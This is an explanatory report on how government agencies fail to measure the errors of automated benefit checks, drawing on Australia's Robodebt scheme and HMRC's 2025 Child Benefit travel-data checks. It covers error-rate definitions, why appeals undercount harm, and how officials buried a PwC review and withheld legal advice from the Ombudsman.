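# Why organisations fail to measure the harms of their own automated systems

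## What would it mean to measure the harm an automated system does?

In an automated benefit check, a government agency uses a computer to search its records for people who may be receiving money they are not entitled to. Overpayments give agencies a reason to run these checks. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, estimated that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit through fraud and error in 2024-25, or 2.0% of its spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). But the checks also flag people who have done nothing wrong. This happened on a large scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the UK's Child Benefit checks of 2025. The agencies in charge often could not say how many of the people they pursued were innocent.

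Part of the difficulty is that "how many were wrong?" has several honest answers, and they can lie far apart.

### From data match to appeal

A check begins by comparing two sets of records or by ranking people with a risk score. In the British case, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for a long time. In the Australian case, the welfare department compared the earnings recipients had declared with those employers had reported to the tax office. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), the department then weighted each discrepancy by its size and by how long the person had been on benefit.

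The system's output is a flag that a person may be ineligible, overpaid or fraudulent, raised before anyone has established the facts. Many flags have an innocent explanation. The British data recorded people who booked a flight and then cancelled the trip, and people who flew out and came home by ferry. In Australia, people raised concerns with the Ombudsman about debts that arose because a recipient had declared wages from "Maccas" while the tax office listed the employer under another name.

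The organisation then sends a letter. HMRC suspended the payment at once and gave the claimant a month to prove UK residence, asking for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. The Australian department at first gave people 21 days to go online and confirm or correct an income figure.

Many agencies apply a non-response default, a rule that treats a person who does not answer a letter as ineligible or in debt. HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer. In the same situation, the Australian system took the person's earnings figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the period of the job and calculated a debt from the result, although the law based entitlement on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

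After the decision, the agency moves to recover the money. The Robodebt royal commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, lists the methods: deductions from current benefits, repayment plans, debt collectors, and the seizure of tax refunds. The last step is the appeal, which usually has two stages: the agency reviews its own decision, and only then can the person go to a tribunal.

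The degree of automation varies. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated process, decided when to open enquiries, suspend payments and end eligibility. The Australian system sent letters and raised debts automatically. This difference matters less for counting errors than it seems to, because in both cases data matching determined who was questioned, and anyone who didn't answer had the case decided against them.

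### One system, four error rates

A false positive is a person whom the agency flags or penalises even though they did nothing wrong and were entitled to what they received. Counting false positives requires ground truth, meaning the facts of each case as a careful independent check would establish them. The count gives two standard rates, depending on the denominator. The false discovery rate divides it by the number of people flagged, and the false-positive rate divides it by the number of entitled people, flagged or not.

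An invented example shows how far apart measures of harm can be. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 98,000 are entitled and 2,000 are ineligible. Its system flags 3,000 people, of whom 1,500 are ineligible and 1,500 are false positives. Of the false positives, 900 reply to the agency's letter and clear themselves. The other 600 don't reply, and the agency records them as ineligible. Later, 150 of those 600 win appeals.

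| What someone might report as the error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals won, as a share of flags | 150 ÷ 3,000 | 5% |
| People cleared on reply, as a share of flags | 900 ÷ 3,000 | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 1,500 ÷ 3,000 | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1,500 ÷ 98,000 | about 1.5% |

All of these calculations are correct. The 50% is the chance that a flag is wrong, which matters to a person who has just opened the letter, or to an official deciding whether a flag alone justifies stopping someone's money. The 1.5% is the chance that an entitled claimant is flagged at all. It is small because entitled claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a system that rarely flags an entitled person can produce as many wrong flags as right ones.

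HMRC's figures show the same gap between the error rate across all recipients and the rate among those whose payments stopped. Before the 2025 rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would draw in less than 1% of eligible Child Benefit recipients. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims were eligible. That is about 14,000 claims, or 0.2% of the 6.9 million families on the benefit, so the estimate held.

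In the invented example, the agency's own files would list 2,100 people as ineligible, a success rate of 70%. The 2,100 would include 600 entitled people who stayed silent, because they look the same on file as the 1,500 who really were ineligible. Appeals would remove 150 of the 600. The agency would still count the other 450 as successes and include their money in any estimate of savings.

The 30% also has a real counterpart in Australia, where about 20% of the people who received a letter about a discrepancy turned out to have no debt once they had explained it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected to calling this an "error" rate because a department may reasonably ask people to explain a discrepancy. The objection is fair, but the figure also leaves out everyone who owed nothing and never replied, so it is not an upper limit on the error either.

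Ground truth is harder to establish than the example suggests. Whether an agency records someone as eligible depends on how much proof it demands. Part-way through the British rollout, HMRC began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the evidence threshold. Some of the 59% may therefore have been ineligible. A debt can also exist but be wrong in amount. One Australian casual worker's debt fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once an official used her payslips. She does not count as a false positive because she owed something, but the first demand was more than six times the corrected amount.

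Even the number of people affected can depend on how "affected" is defined. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, while the investigation it accompanied implies about 14,000. The difference is close to the 5,327 payments that HMRC reinstated automatically after looking at payroll records, so the lower count probably leaves those people out. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) gives a third figure, but it counts reinstated cases, which need not match the number of people found eligible.

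### Why appeals and complaints undercount error

An error leads to a successful appeal only if the person affected finds out about the decision, realises it is wrong, gets proof and keeps going. People drop out at every step, so successful appeals undercount errors. Even so, agencies often cite low numbers of appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound.

Many people affected by an automated decision never find out about it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the department wrote to the last address it held, and some people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes former welfare recipients who had moved house or had no reason to check their government inbox, and others who could not reply because of disability or distress.

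Others find out about a decision but do not see the mistake in it. A casual security guard accepted the income figure on his screen because it was his correct total for the year, not knowing that the system would spread it over fortnights when he had not worked. The resulting debt of $3,777.43 fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

Proof is another obstacle. The check reached back about five years, but at least at the start of the scheme, the department's own website told people to keep payslips for six months, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times. Some employers had since closed.

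Very few cases reached the appeals tribunal. The department sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people in 2016. It told a Senate inquiry that the tribunal received 106 applications between July 2016 and the end of February 2017, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems. The periods do not match exactly, so the ratio is rough, but it is less than one application for every thousand people sent a notice.

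The figure is quite different among the cases that did reach a decision. SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports that the tribunal had decided more than 400 cases and set aside a third of the debts. Rachel Siewert, an Australian senator, argued that this should raise concerns about the debts nobody had appealed. Her warning is reasonable, but the one-third rate would not work as an estimate for all debts, because people choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case and plenty of payslips are presumably more likely to do so. The true error rate could be far from either figure.

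Complaint counts have the same weakness and a few others. The Australian department reported that complaints amounted to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that some unhappy people had never complained officially, or had raised concerns that the department did not log as complaints, and thought that staff had settled many other cases by reassessing the debt. In Britain, HMRC noted that complaints about Child Benefit had not risen during the rollout. That count covered the whole benefit, so a rise among the roughly 24,000 suspended claims could easily have gone unnoticed. Telephone calls were more informative, rising from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025 to 19% in the week of 3 November.

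### The people whom nobody checked

In the invented example, the system leaves 97,000 people unflagged. Of these, 500 are ineligible, which is a quarter of all ineligible claimants. The agency cannot know this if it opens only the files that the system flags. If the unflagged group included 5,000 ineligible people instead of 500, the system would miss more than three-quarters of all ineligible claimants, but every flag, letter, reply and appeal in the agency's records would be the same.

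HMRC had a similar problem before it began using travel data. It looked for claimants who had left the UK partly by searching for people who had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving. HMRC recognised that this search could not find people who had told nobody.

Results from one set of flagged cases may not hold for another. For years the Australian department investigated only the 20,000 or so highest-risk discrepancies among the roughly 300,000 it found annually. In 2015 it moved on to the next 100,000, and then to all the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that a greater share of the later cases may have turned out not to be debts. To get results that apply to everyone, an agency has to check a random sample of all decisions, both flagged and unflagged.

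### Wrong decisions, burdens and consequences

An error rate counts people. It does not describe what happened to them, and at least three different things can happen.

One harm is the wrong decision itself. In the invented example, 600 people receive one and 450 never get it corrected. Another is the burden of disproving the flag, which falls on all the entitled people who try, including the 900 who succeed. That burden varies. In the 2025 rollout, HMRC's form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area ran to 14 pages and more than 70 questions, compared with six pages for other destinations. In Australia, officials once carried most of the burden and could require an employer to supply payroll records. Under the automated system, the department stopped doing that and left recipients to find the evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes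 this as a shift in how the department found facts and in the quality of information it was prepared to base decisions on.

The harm also includes the resulting debt, stress and lost income. One Australian woman got her debt notice a few days before she gave birth. Her baby was sick in hospital, and by the time she could deal with it five weeks later, the department had already passed the debt to collectors. The debt eventually fell from $2,914.20 to $610.07. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that some people paid by borrowing or by drawing early on their retirement savings.

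The consequences of a system's errors can change even if its error rates do not. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments. This alone would not make the system's flags more accurate, but it prevents eligible claimants who answer in time from losing income while HMRC reviews their evidence.

Measuring consequences therefore requires separate data on how long people went without money and what they did to get by. HMRC could not give auditors an average time for reinstating a payment. It did point to the low level of compensation, £3,200 paid to 51 people by April 2026. But HMRC paid only claimants who could show financial loss or distress, so the total undercounts harm for much the same reasons that appeals undercount error.

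### Who can make an agency answer

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from reviews by bodies that the agency does not control. These bodies differ in what they can demand.

A royal commission, which the Australian government sets up for a single inquiry, has the strongest powers. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026), a commissioner can summon witnesses, question them on oath, and demand documents or written statements. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices for information and documents, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Its report quotes emails and briefs at length because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later used notices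 and private hearings too, but it examined specific conduct and six people the royal commission had referred to it, rather than the scheme as a whole.

Parliamentary inquiries work mainly by questioning ministers and officials. House of Commons committees can formally send for people and papers, but in practice they depend heavily on cooperation. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, planned its hearing on the Child Benefit checks around the audit office's investigation.

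Audit offices have a legal right to see the records of the departments they audit, and they can do their own calculations. The National Audit Office recalculated HMRC's results using the same denominator for the pilot and the rollout. An ombudsman starts from individual complaints and makes recommendations, which an agency may decline. Australia's ombudsman evidently had too little power, since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legally requiring agencies to help with the ombudsman's investigations and giving the ombudsman a further power to obtain information, modelled on one in the law governing the Auditor-General.

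All of these powers are limited to the records that exist. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked the Australian department how many of its automated debts were likely to be too high, and the department replied that it had never modelled this.

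## Why did Australia's welfare agency not know how many of its debts were wrong?

The reply came from the Department of Human Services, which ran Australia's welfare payments under the name Centrelink. But the department had tested the scheme's method, income averaging, in 2014, before Robodebt began. It compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% of the averaged debts came to a different amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes differences of any size and in either direction, so it does not show how many people owed nothing, but it gave the department a strong reason to find out.

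### How averaging produces a debt

Welfare entitlements legally depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office normally has only a yearly total from each employer. Averaging divides that total evenly to estimate earnings for each fortnight.

A person might earn $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefit for the second half. They correctly declare no earnings while on benefit. The tax office records $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 for each of the 26 fortnights.

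| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $500 | $500 |

The department would conclude that this person had failed to declare $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $6,500 in all. It would then demand repayment of any benefit that someone with that income should not have received. Averaging also makes the person's earnings in the first half of the year look too low, but this doesn't offset the debt, because they weren't claiming benefit then.

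The example assumes that the employer reported the job as lasting all year. The online system that the department launched in July 2016 averaged earnings over the employment dates in the tax data, so correct dates would have prevented this debt. But the dates could be wrong, and even correct dates could span long periods without work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gave the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday but whose employer reports a single job running from the first day to the last.

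Averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary a lot from fortnight to fortnight. The royal commission therefore concluded that the results were "frequently inaccurate", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Some people with uneven earnings ended up better off than they should have been.

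The department already knew that averaging income could give incorrect results. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had used averaging since the early 1980s, but its guidelines allowed this only after staff had tried every possible way to find out what the person actually earned. The guidelines also included the warning "If income varied greatly during the year, the result may be incorrect".

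### The records the department stopped collecting

Under the old process, a compliance officer investigating a discrepancy sent the person a legal notice asking for payslips or similar proof. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a calculator to find out whether the person had been overpaid. This was expensive, and the department managed only about 20,000 investigations a year. But each completed investigation gave it a figure close to the true one. Debts calculated this way were the only ones it could compare its averaged debts with in 2014.

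The department stopped sending legal notices and contacting employers in July 2015, a year before the online system was ready. In an interim stage covering 100,000 cases, staff sent each person a letter and averaged the tax data if they got no reply. The online system then automated this approach. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016-17, almost 40 times as many as before, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman listed the end of requests to employers among the main sources of efficiency. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials had suggested in a June 2014 minute that the process be promoted as a way to relieve third parties of a regulatory burden.

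The system also averaged the earnings of some people who responded. If a person entered their earnings for only some fortnights, the system spread the rest of the yearly total over the gaps. If their figures fell outside the range the department considered reasonable, and they could not prove them, the department used the tax data instead.

In each of these situations, the department had no complete, verified record of fortnightly earnings to check its estimate against. It would learn of an error only if it looked for evidence itself or the person affected provided proof.

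Two of the complaints that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated show how much persistence this took. One woman had left her job in November 2010 and then claimed benefit, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She did not answer the first letter in 2016, and the system raised a debt of $5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. A compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and a collection agency told her to pay immediately. In January 2017, an official reassessed the case by hand and reduced the debt to zero. The department could have avoided all this by checking its own files, which showed that it had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010.

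The other woman had been studying and working casually for several employers. She agreed with the yearly totals on her screen, and the system raised a debt of $4,386.09. One of the employers had closed and another had archived its records. After a collection agency demanded payment, she agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. A manual reassessment later cut the debt to $507.55. By then she had emailed the Minister for Social Services to say that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. The department apparently did not count her email as a complaint.

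Two complaints cannot show how common such errors were. But in both, the error was discovered only because the woman kept disputing the debt until an official checked her earnings by hand.

### What the 2015 pilot measured

The department tested the new approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. The first phase covered 1,000 people, chosen at random from those with debts for 2010-11. At one site, staff averaged the earnings before speaking to the person, and at the other they did it during the call. The second phase covered 1,600 people from several risk categories over three years, and call-centre staff did the calculations. The department also wanted to test a new letter and see whether people would accept the tax office's figures.

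According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 69.6% of interventions in the pilot resulted in a debt, and the average debt was $2,546.21. In the risk categories that the department was targeting, 76.8% of interventions resulted in a debt. After the first letter, 40% of people contacted the department, and half of those proceeded using the tax data. About 2% appealed, below the normal rate.

These figures describe how much money the process would bring in and how people would react to it, but not whether the debts were right. The response figures should have worried the department, because about 60% of people never responded and another 20% accepted the tax office's figures. For roughly four people in five, the calculation therefore relied on data that nobody had compared with a payslip.

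The appeals were not very reassuring either. Of the 45 people who appealed, nine withdrew after officials explained the decision further. By the time the department wrote up the pilot, it had finished eight appeals and changed its decision in seven, varying five and setting aside two. Most of the changes concerned slight miscalculations, and eight cases are far too few to give an error rate. But if nearly all completed appeals lead to a correction, a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the other decisions were right.

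The pilot also came too late to affect the decision to go ahead. The royal commission's chronology, as the Attorney-General's Department summarises it, places the pilot in May and June 2015, after the cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The Ombudsman's report, however, places it before the government's approval. The final report on the pilot is dated 25 August, after the interim stage began on 1 July.

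Officials then drafted a brief on the results for the secretary, the department's most senior official, but according to an email from November 2015, it would not go to her. The royal commission thought that someone might have told her the results in person because she preferred not to have them in writing, or that her staff might have been afraid to bring her bad news.

### Savings that depended on the number of debts

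The government had already put the expected savings in its budget by the time of the pilot. The estimates overstated both the number of debts the department would raise and their average size, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. The department had also assumed that far fewer people would fail to respond than did in the pilot.

An inflated debt looks like a larger saving until somebody corrects it. A study that found many inflated debts would have reduced the savings that the department had promised the government, so officials had a reason not to want one. The savings figures cannot show whether this was why they never did such a study.

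Probably no one outside the two welfare departments could have tested the estimates properly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that these departments document the basis for their assumptions, including their data sources, and give this to the Department of Finance when asking it to agree to a costing, so that Finance could "properly investigate and test" the assumptions. The commission probably would not have recommended this if Finance had been able to test them in 2015.

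The ministers who approved the scheme were even less able to ask about errors from averaging, because the proposal they were given did not mention it. Officials had written that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", although the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, had advised that the plan would require a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

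The government came to rely more on the money. In December 2016, as public complaints mounted, it announced further welfare compliance measures whose savings made up a significant part of its plan to balance the budget, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Meanwhile, costs rose because so many people needed help that the welfare agency had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. It became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later wrote of the "unreality" of the projections.

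### What happened to warnings from staff

Some of the department's employees could see the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the new process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. She raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later with her assistant director and director. The online system had not yet started, so the department still had time to change it.

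A year later, on 25 January 2017, Taylor wrote to the secretary. The same day, the secretary emailed staff about misrepresentations in the media and assured them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission found that this assurance was false and that the secretary had failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor and another whistleblower.

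The online system also gave front-line staff fewer chances to notice errors. The department told its customer service staff to direct people back to the website first, and it put a note saying so on many people's files. Staff who did this did not look at the person's payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that many callers had trouble getting past this stage, partly because the department had left its specialist helpline number off the letters.

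The department did analyse the complaints it received. In January 2017 it found that the main themes were confusing letters, uncertainty about what to do next, and calls to the wrong unit. These were all problems with using the system, and the department made improvements in response. The accuracy of the debts was not a main theme, possibly because many people with an inflated debt did not know how the system had calculated it.

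The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when designing new programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering what staff tell them.

### The dispute over the "20 per cent"

In early 2017, the public argument about accuracy centred on the department's disclosure that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics described the other 20% as an error rate. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) put the reported error at about 4,000 of the 20,000 "debt collection notices" sent each week. But these figures appear to refer to the first letters, which did not yet demand money.

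Besides objecting to the label, the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the figure was much the same under the old manual process, when the share of cases the department dropped after contacting the person ranged from 17.23% in 2007-08 to 25.5% in 2009-10. The Ombudsman would have been concerned if the share had been significantly higher under the online system, and took some comfort that it was not.

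The comparison is less reassuring than it seems because, although the 20% who were cleared might be similar in both systems, the other 80% had gone through very different checks. Officers in the old system normally checked the remaining cases against payslips or payroll records before raising a debt, whereas the remaining cases in the new system included everyone who had not replied.

The mix of cases had also changed to include lower-risk discrepancies, so the share of people who owed nothing should have risen. If it stayed at 20%, the new process may have been clearing too few people.

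The figures from other stages of the scheme fit this suspicion:

| Stage | Share of cases that ended without a debt |
|---|---|
| Manual investigations, 2007-08 to 2009-10 | 17% to 26% |
| Pilot, 2015 | 30% |
| Online system, July to December 2016 | about 20% |
| Revised online system, from February 2017 | about 48% |

The last figure comes from the royal commission, via the Attorney-General's Department. Before that stage, the welfare agency had made it much easier for people to show that they owed nothing. It sent the first letter by registered post, tried to telephone people who did not reply, accepted bank statements through the website and passed complicated cases to staff. The share of people with no debt then more than doubled. This increase would be expected if the 2016 process had charged many people who owed nothing, but it does not prove that, because the agency was by then reviewing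 different cases, which may have been less likely to involve a debt.

Even after these changes, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations between 2017-18 and 2019-20. Officials had publicly defended the method as a "last resort".

### The missing modelling and the sample test

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reached two conclusions about the debts' accuracy that are hard to reconcile. It found that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" when the department made the decision. It also found that, without modelling, the department could not say how many debts were too high or too low, or by what margin.

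The first statement is about arithmetic. If the system starts from earnings of $500 a fortnight, it will correctly calculate the debt of a person who earned $500 a fortnight. But whether the person owes anything depends on whether they actually earned that amount. The Ombudsman's office also had incomplete information, because officials were withholding legal advice from it.

To find out how many debts were wrong, the Ombudsman suggested that the department test "a sizeable sample" of them, covering people who had not answered the first letter, people who had gone online and people who had got in touch some other way. Including those who had not answered was essential, because averaging had produced their debts without any input from them.

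This suggestion appeared only in the body of the report and was not one of its eight formal recommendations. The eighth was for a "comprehensive evaluation" before any further expansion and more thought about the risk of recovering too much. The department could do both without estimating an error rate. It agreed to all eight, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) later found "significant progress" in carrying them out. That follow-up was about the recommendations, and it remains unclear whether the department ever tested a sample of its debts.

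The agency did get one related study. In February 2017, two months before the Ombudsman published the suggestion, Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, began work on a report about the accuracy of the tax office's data, including "error-rates", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The royal commission considered the report of limited use. Even an excellent study of the tax data could not have shown how many debts were wrong, because a debt could be wrong when the tax data was correct, as with the $13,000 figure for the person who worked for half the year.

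### What ministers said about accuracy

The government defended the scheme even though it had no error rate. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, insisted in early 2017 that "the system is working well", according to his opposition counterpart, Linda Burney, quoted in Pro Bono Australia. The department answered journalists with standard lines. The royal commission found that nobody critically evaluated their accuracy, because the people in charge of them were more concerned with getting the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible".

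Officials also left out the Ombudsman's conditions when they passed on its findings. The Ombudsman's 2017 report accepted that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the person could find the right earnings information and enter it properly. According to the Attorney-General's Department, when Michael Keenan took over as minister that December, his department told him that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to determine debts accurately. The royal commission thought that he would have learned otherwise if he had read the report closely. It also found that Keenan knew averaging could produce inaccurate debts.

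The commission's harshest finding on this point was that Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in 2019, had made public statements about the accuracy of the debts using statistics he knew could not be right. Robert replied that cabinet solidarity required him to defend the government's programmes whether or not he agreed with them. The commission accepted that he had to support cabinet decisions in public, but it did not accept that this obliged him to make false statements of fact.

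Critics had no good figure of their own to set against such claims. The best known was the 20% figure, which the government could truthfully say was not an error rate. A proper sample test would have given both sides better evidence.

### How many debts the government cancelled

The government stopped averaging because of a legal opinion. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the method did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission records that it also promised to repay the money it had wrongly recovered.

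*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, reports that the scheme raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost $752 million.

The government cancelled a debt if averaging had played any part in it, whether the person owed nothing, a tenth of the sum or all of it. The total of 433,000 therefore almost certainly includes some people who had been overpaid, so it is not the number of false positives. To find out how many owed nothing, someone would have to get the payroll records that the department stopped requesting in 2015, and some of the employers no longer exist.

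## What happened when outsiders asked about Robodebt?

In early 2017, the consulting firm PwC was reviewing Robodebt for the Department of Human Services, the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating it, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was hearing appeals from people who disputed their debts. Each of the three learned things that could have shown ministers how weak the basis for the debts was, but the scheme continued until late 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since published many of the emails and much of the sworn evidence, so readers can follow what happened to each inquiry almost day by day.

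### The report that PwC never delivered

On 31 January 2017, Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of Human Services, phoned Terry Weber, a partner at PwC. She told him she was concerned about the scheme's targets and that an external organisation should review its processes. The department agreed to pay about $854,000 before tax for a review that would take roughly eight weeks and end with a written report.

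PwC and the department were both careful about what the review would cover. When a member of the PwC team circulated a newspaper article about a likely parliamentary inquiry, a colleague replied that it was critical to keep the scope tight. The department asked PwC to remove references to Centrelink, and then to debt, from the proposal. Shane West, the partner who led the work, later explained that PwC was not supposed to examine debt collection. The first phase did include a question about the legal basis of the department's rules. But the contract did not ask PwC to examine whether averaging produced accurate debts, so even a complete report would probably not have supplied the missing error rate.

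Within a month the department wanted help with its budget. On 9 March, Jason McNamara, the general manager overseeing the review, wrote that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, wanted to know how to increase revenue and reduce spending within weeks. He added that the secretary and the minister, not Golightly, were behind this. That evening, West told Weber that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding".

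PwC helped to develop new criteria for choosing cases, which used statistical analysis to prioritise people with a high probability of debt. Golightly wrote of targeting debts with a 90% probability. The analysis probably relied on the department's past results, which included averaged debts of people who had never replied. If so, the criteria would have favoured cases in which the process tended to produce a debt, whether or not the person owed anything.

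In April, PwC prepared slides for the minister's office while it was still writing the report. Golightly sent detailed comments on them, many about presentation, and asked for several rounds of changes. She wanted the slides to say early on that the new strategies would bring in the debts the department needed and confirm the overall savings. Late on 17 April, she asked PwC to say clearly, if this was its view, that putting the process online had been the right approach and still was, because the media had questioned it. Weber agreed 13 minutes later. On 28 April, West wanted to discuss with Weber how far they were "selling the message of Malisa" rather than presenting their own analysis. He was also concerned that the department would not make the changes it should.

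PwC gave the presentation to Campbell, Golightly and the minister's chief of staff on 19 April, and to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May. By 30 May PwC had also drafted a 106-page report. In it, PwC called the intent of the measures sound, but concluded that the department had to redesign how it carried them out and thoroughly revise the savings it expected. Either Golightly or McNamara had told PwC to call the document an "implementation strategy", and West had started referring to it as the "non-report". PwC never delivered the report. In June the department invited PwC to invoice it for the second half of the fee, and paid the invoice.

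West told the royal commission in 2023 that the department had indicated it would accept the presentation as the final product, according to The New Daily's *Vital robodebt audit never gave final report to DHS*. He agreed that PwC had found many flaws in the system and clear evidence that it would not achieve the savings. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said his evidence "challenges credulity" and suggested the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink" to bury the report.

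The royal commission later found that Campbell had instructed a PwC employee not to provide the report, so that the Ombudsman would not discover that the scheme was unlawful. Campbell said she had wanted PwC to "find and fix" operational problems as they came up. McNamara similarly said he had been buying "arms, legs and brains" and was never interested in outputs. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked both organisations for any record of a decision not to complete the report, but neither had one. It concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

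The secretary, the deputy secretary and the minister all saw PwC's slides, so The New Daily's report that the results "were never shared" with the department is too strong. But the department did not receive a long document setting out the evidence, which a new secretary, an auditor or a Senate committee could later have asked to read.

### What officials told the Ombudsman

On 22 December 2016, before Human Services hired PwC, the Ombudsman's office asked the department how it had considered the online system's potential effect on the accuracy of debts, and requested the relevant documents. In January 2017, the office opened a formal investigation on its own initiative.

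At the end of that month, the office sent Human Services an outline of its report. One manager saw an opportunity "to effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Jonathan Hutson, a senior official, wrote that the goal of the next meeting was to reduce the Ombudsman's areas of concern and "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He said the outline contained remarks based on incorrect press reports rather than evidence. His own department would have been the best source of evidence on accuracy, but it had never modelled how many of its debts were too high.

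The legal advice that officials held back came from lawyers in the other department, Social Services, who had advised in December 2014 that the legislation did not support using annual tax data to work out fortnightly entitlements. Senior officials there circulated this advice among themselves on 15 January 2017, the day before their first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. The same day, Human Services told them that it was using averaging as a "last resort" when it had no other information.

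Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said this surprised her, and she requested new legal advice. Her staff asked Anne Pulford, a lawyer in the department, whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. Pulford replied that it was, but said she was advising "on a general basis", without knowing the source of the information or the period it covered. She later recalled a conversation about needing to find a legal basis for the practice. The royal commission found that her advice was wrong and that pressure on her had influenced it.

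Averaging income was a "last resort" in the old manual process, but Robodebt did it automatically when someone did not reply. An answer that described the old process therefore could not show that Robodebt was lawful.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Two officials thought at first that the request covered only the new advice, not the advice from 2014. The department's lawyers disagreed, and staff drafted a reply that included both. By the afternoon of 23 February, the draft no longer included the 2014 advice, and Wilson approved it as "fine to go". Nobody remembered removing the advice, but Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably done so or told someone else to.

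The Ombudsman's staff noticed the gap because Human Services had given them a 2015 brief to ministers, which mentioned that Social Services thought the plan would require a change in the law. They asked for that advice on 24 February, and Social Services sent them both documents on 1 March. In its covering explanation, the department claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet its concerns, so the scheme differed from the plan its lawyers had considered in 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found this misleading. Both the original plan and the final scheme averaged people's income by default if they did not respond.

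This explanation does not seem to have fooled the investigators. The Ombudsman's office had the legal advice by 1 March, and a draft of its report from 10 March had an appendix that described the averaging process precisely, identified its deficiencies and correctly concluded that the legislation did not authorise it. The office removed the appendix before publishing the report in April, for reasons that remain unexplained. Officials hiding the advice is therefore not enough to explain why the published report left out this conclusion.

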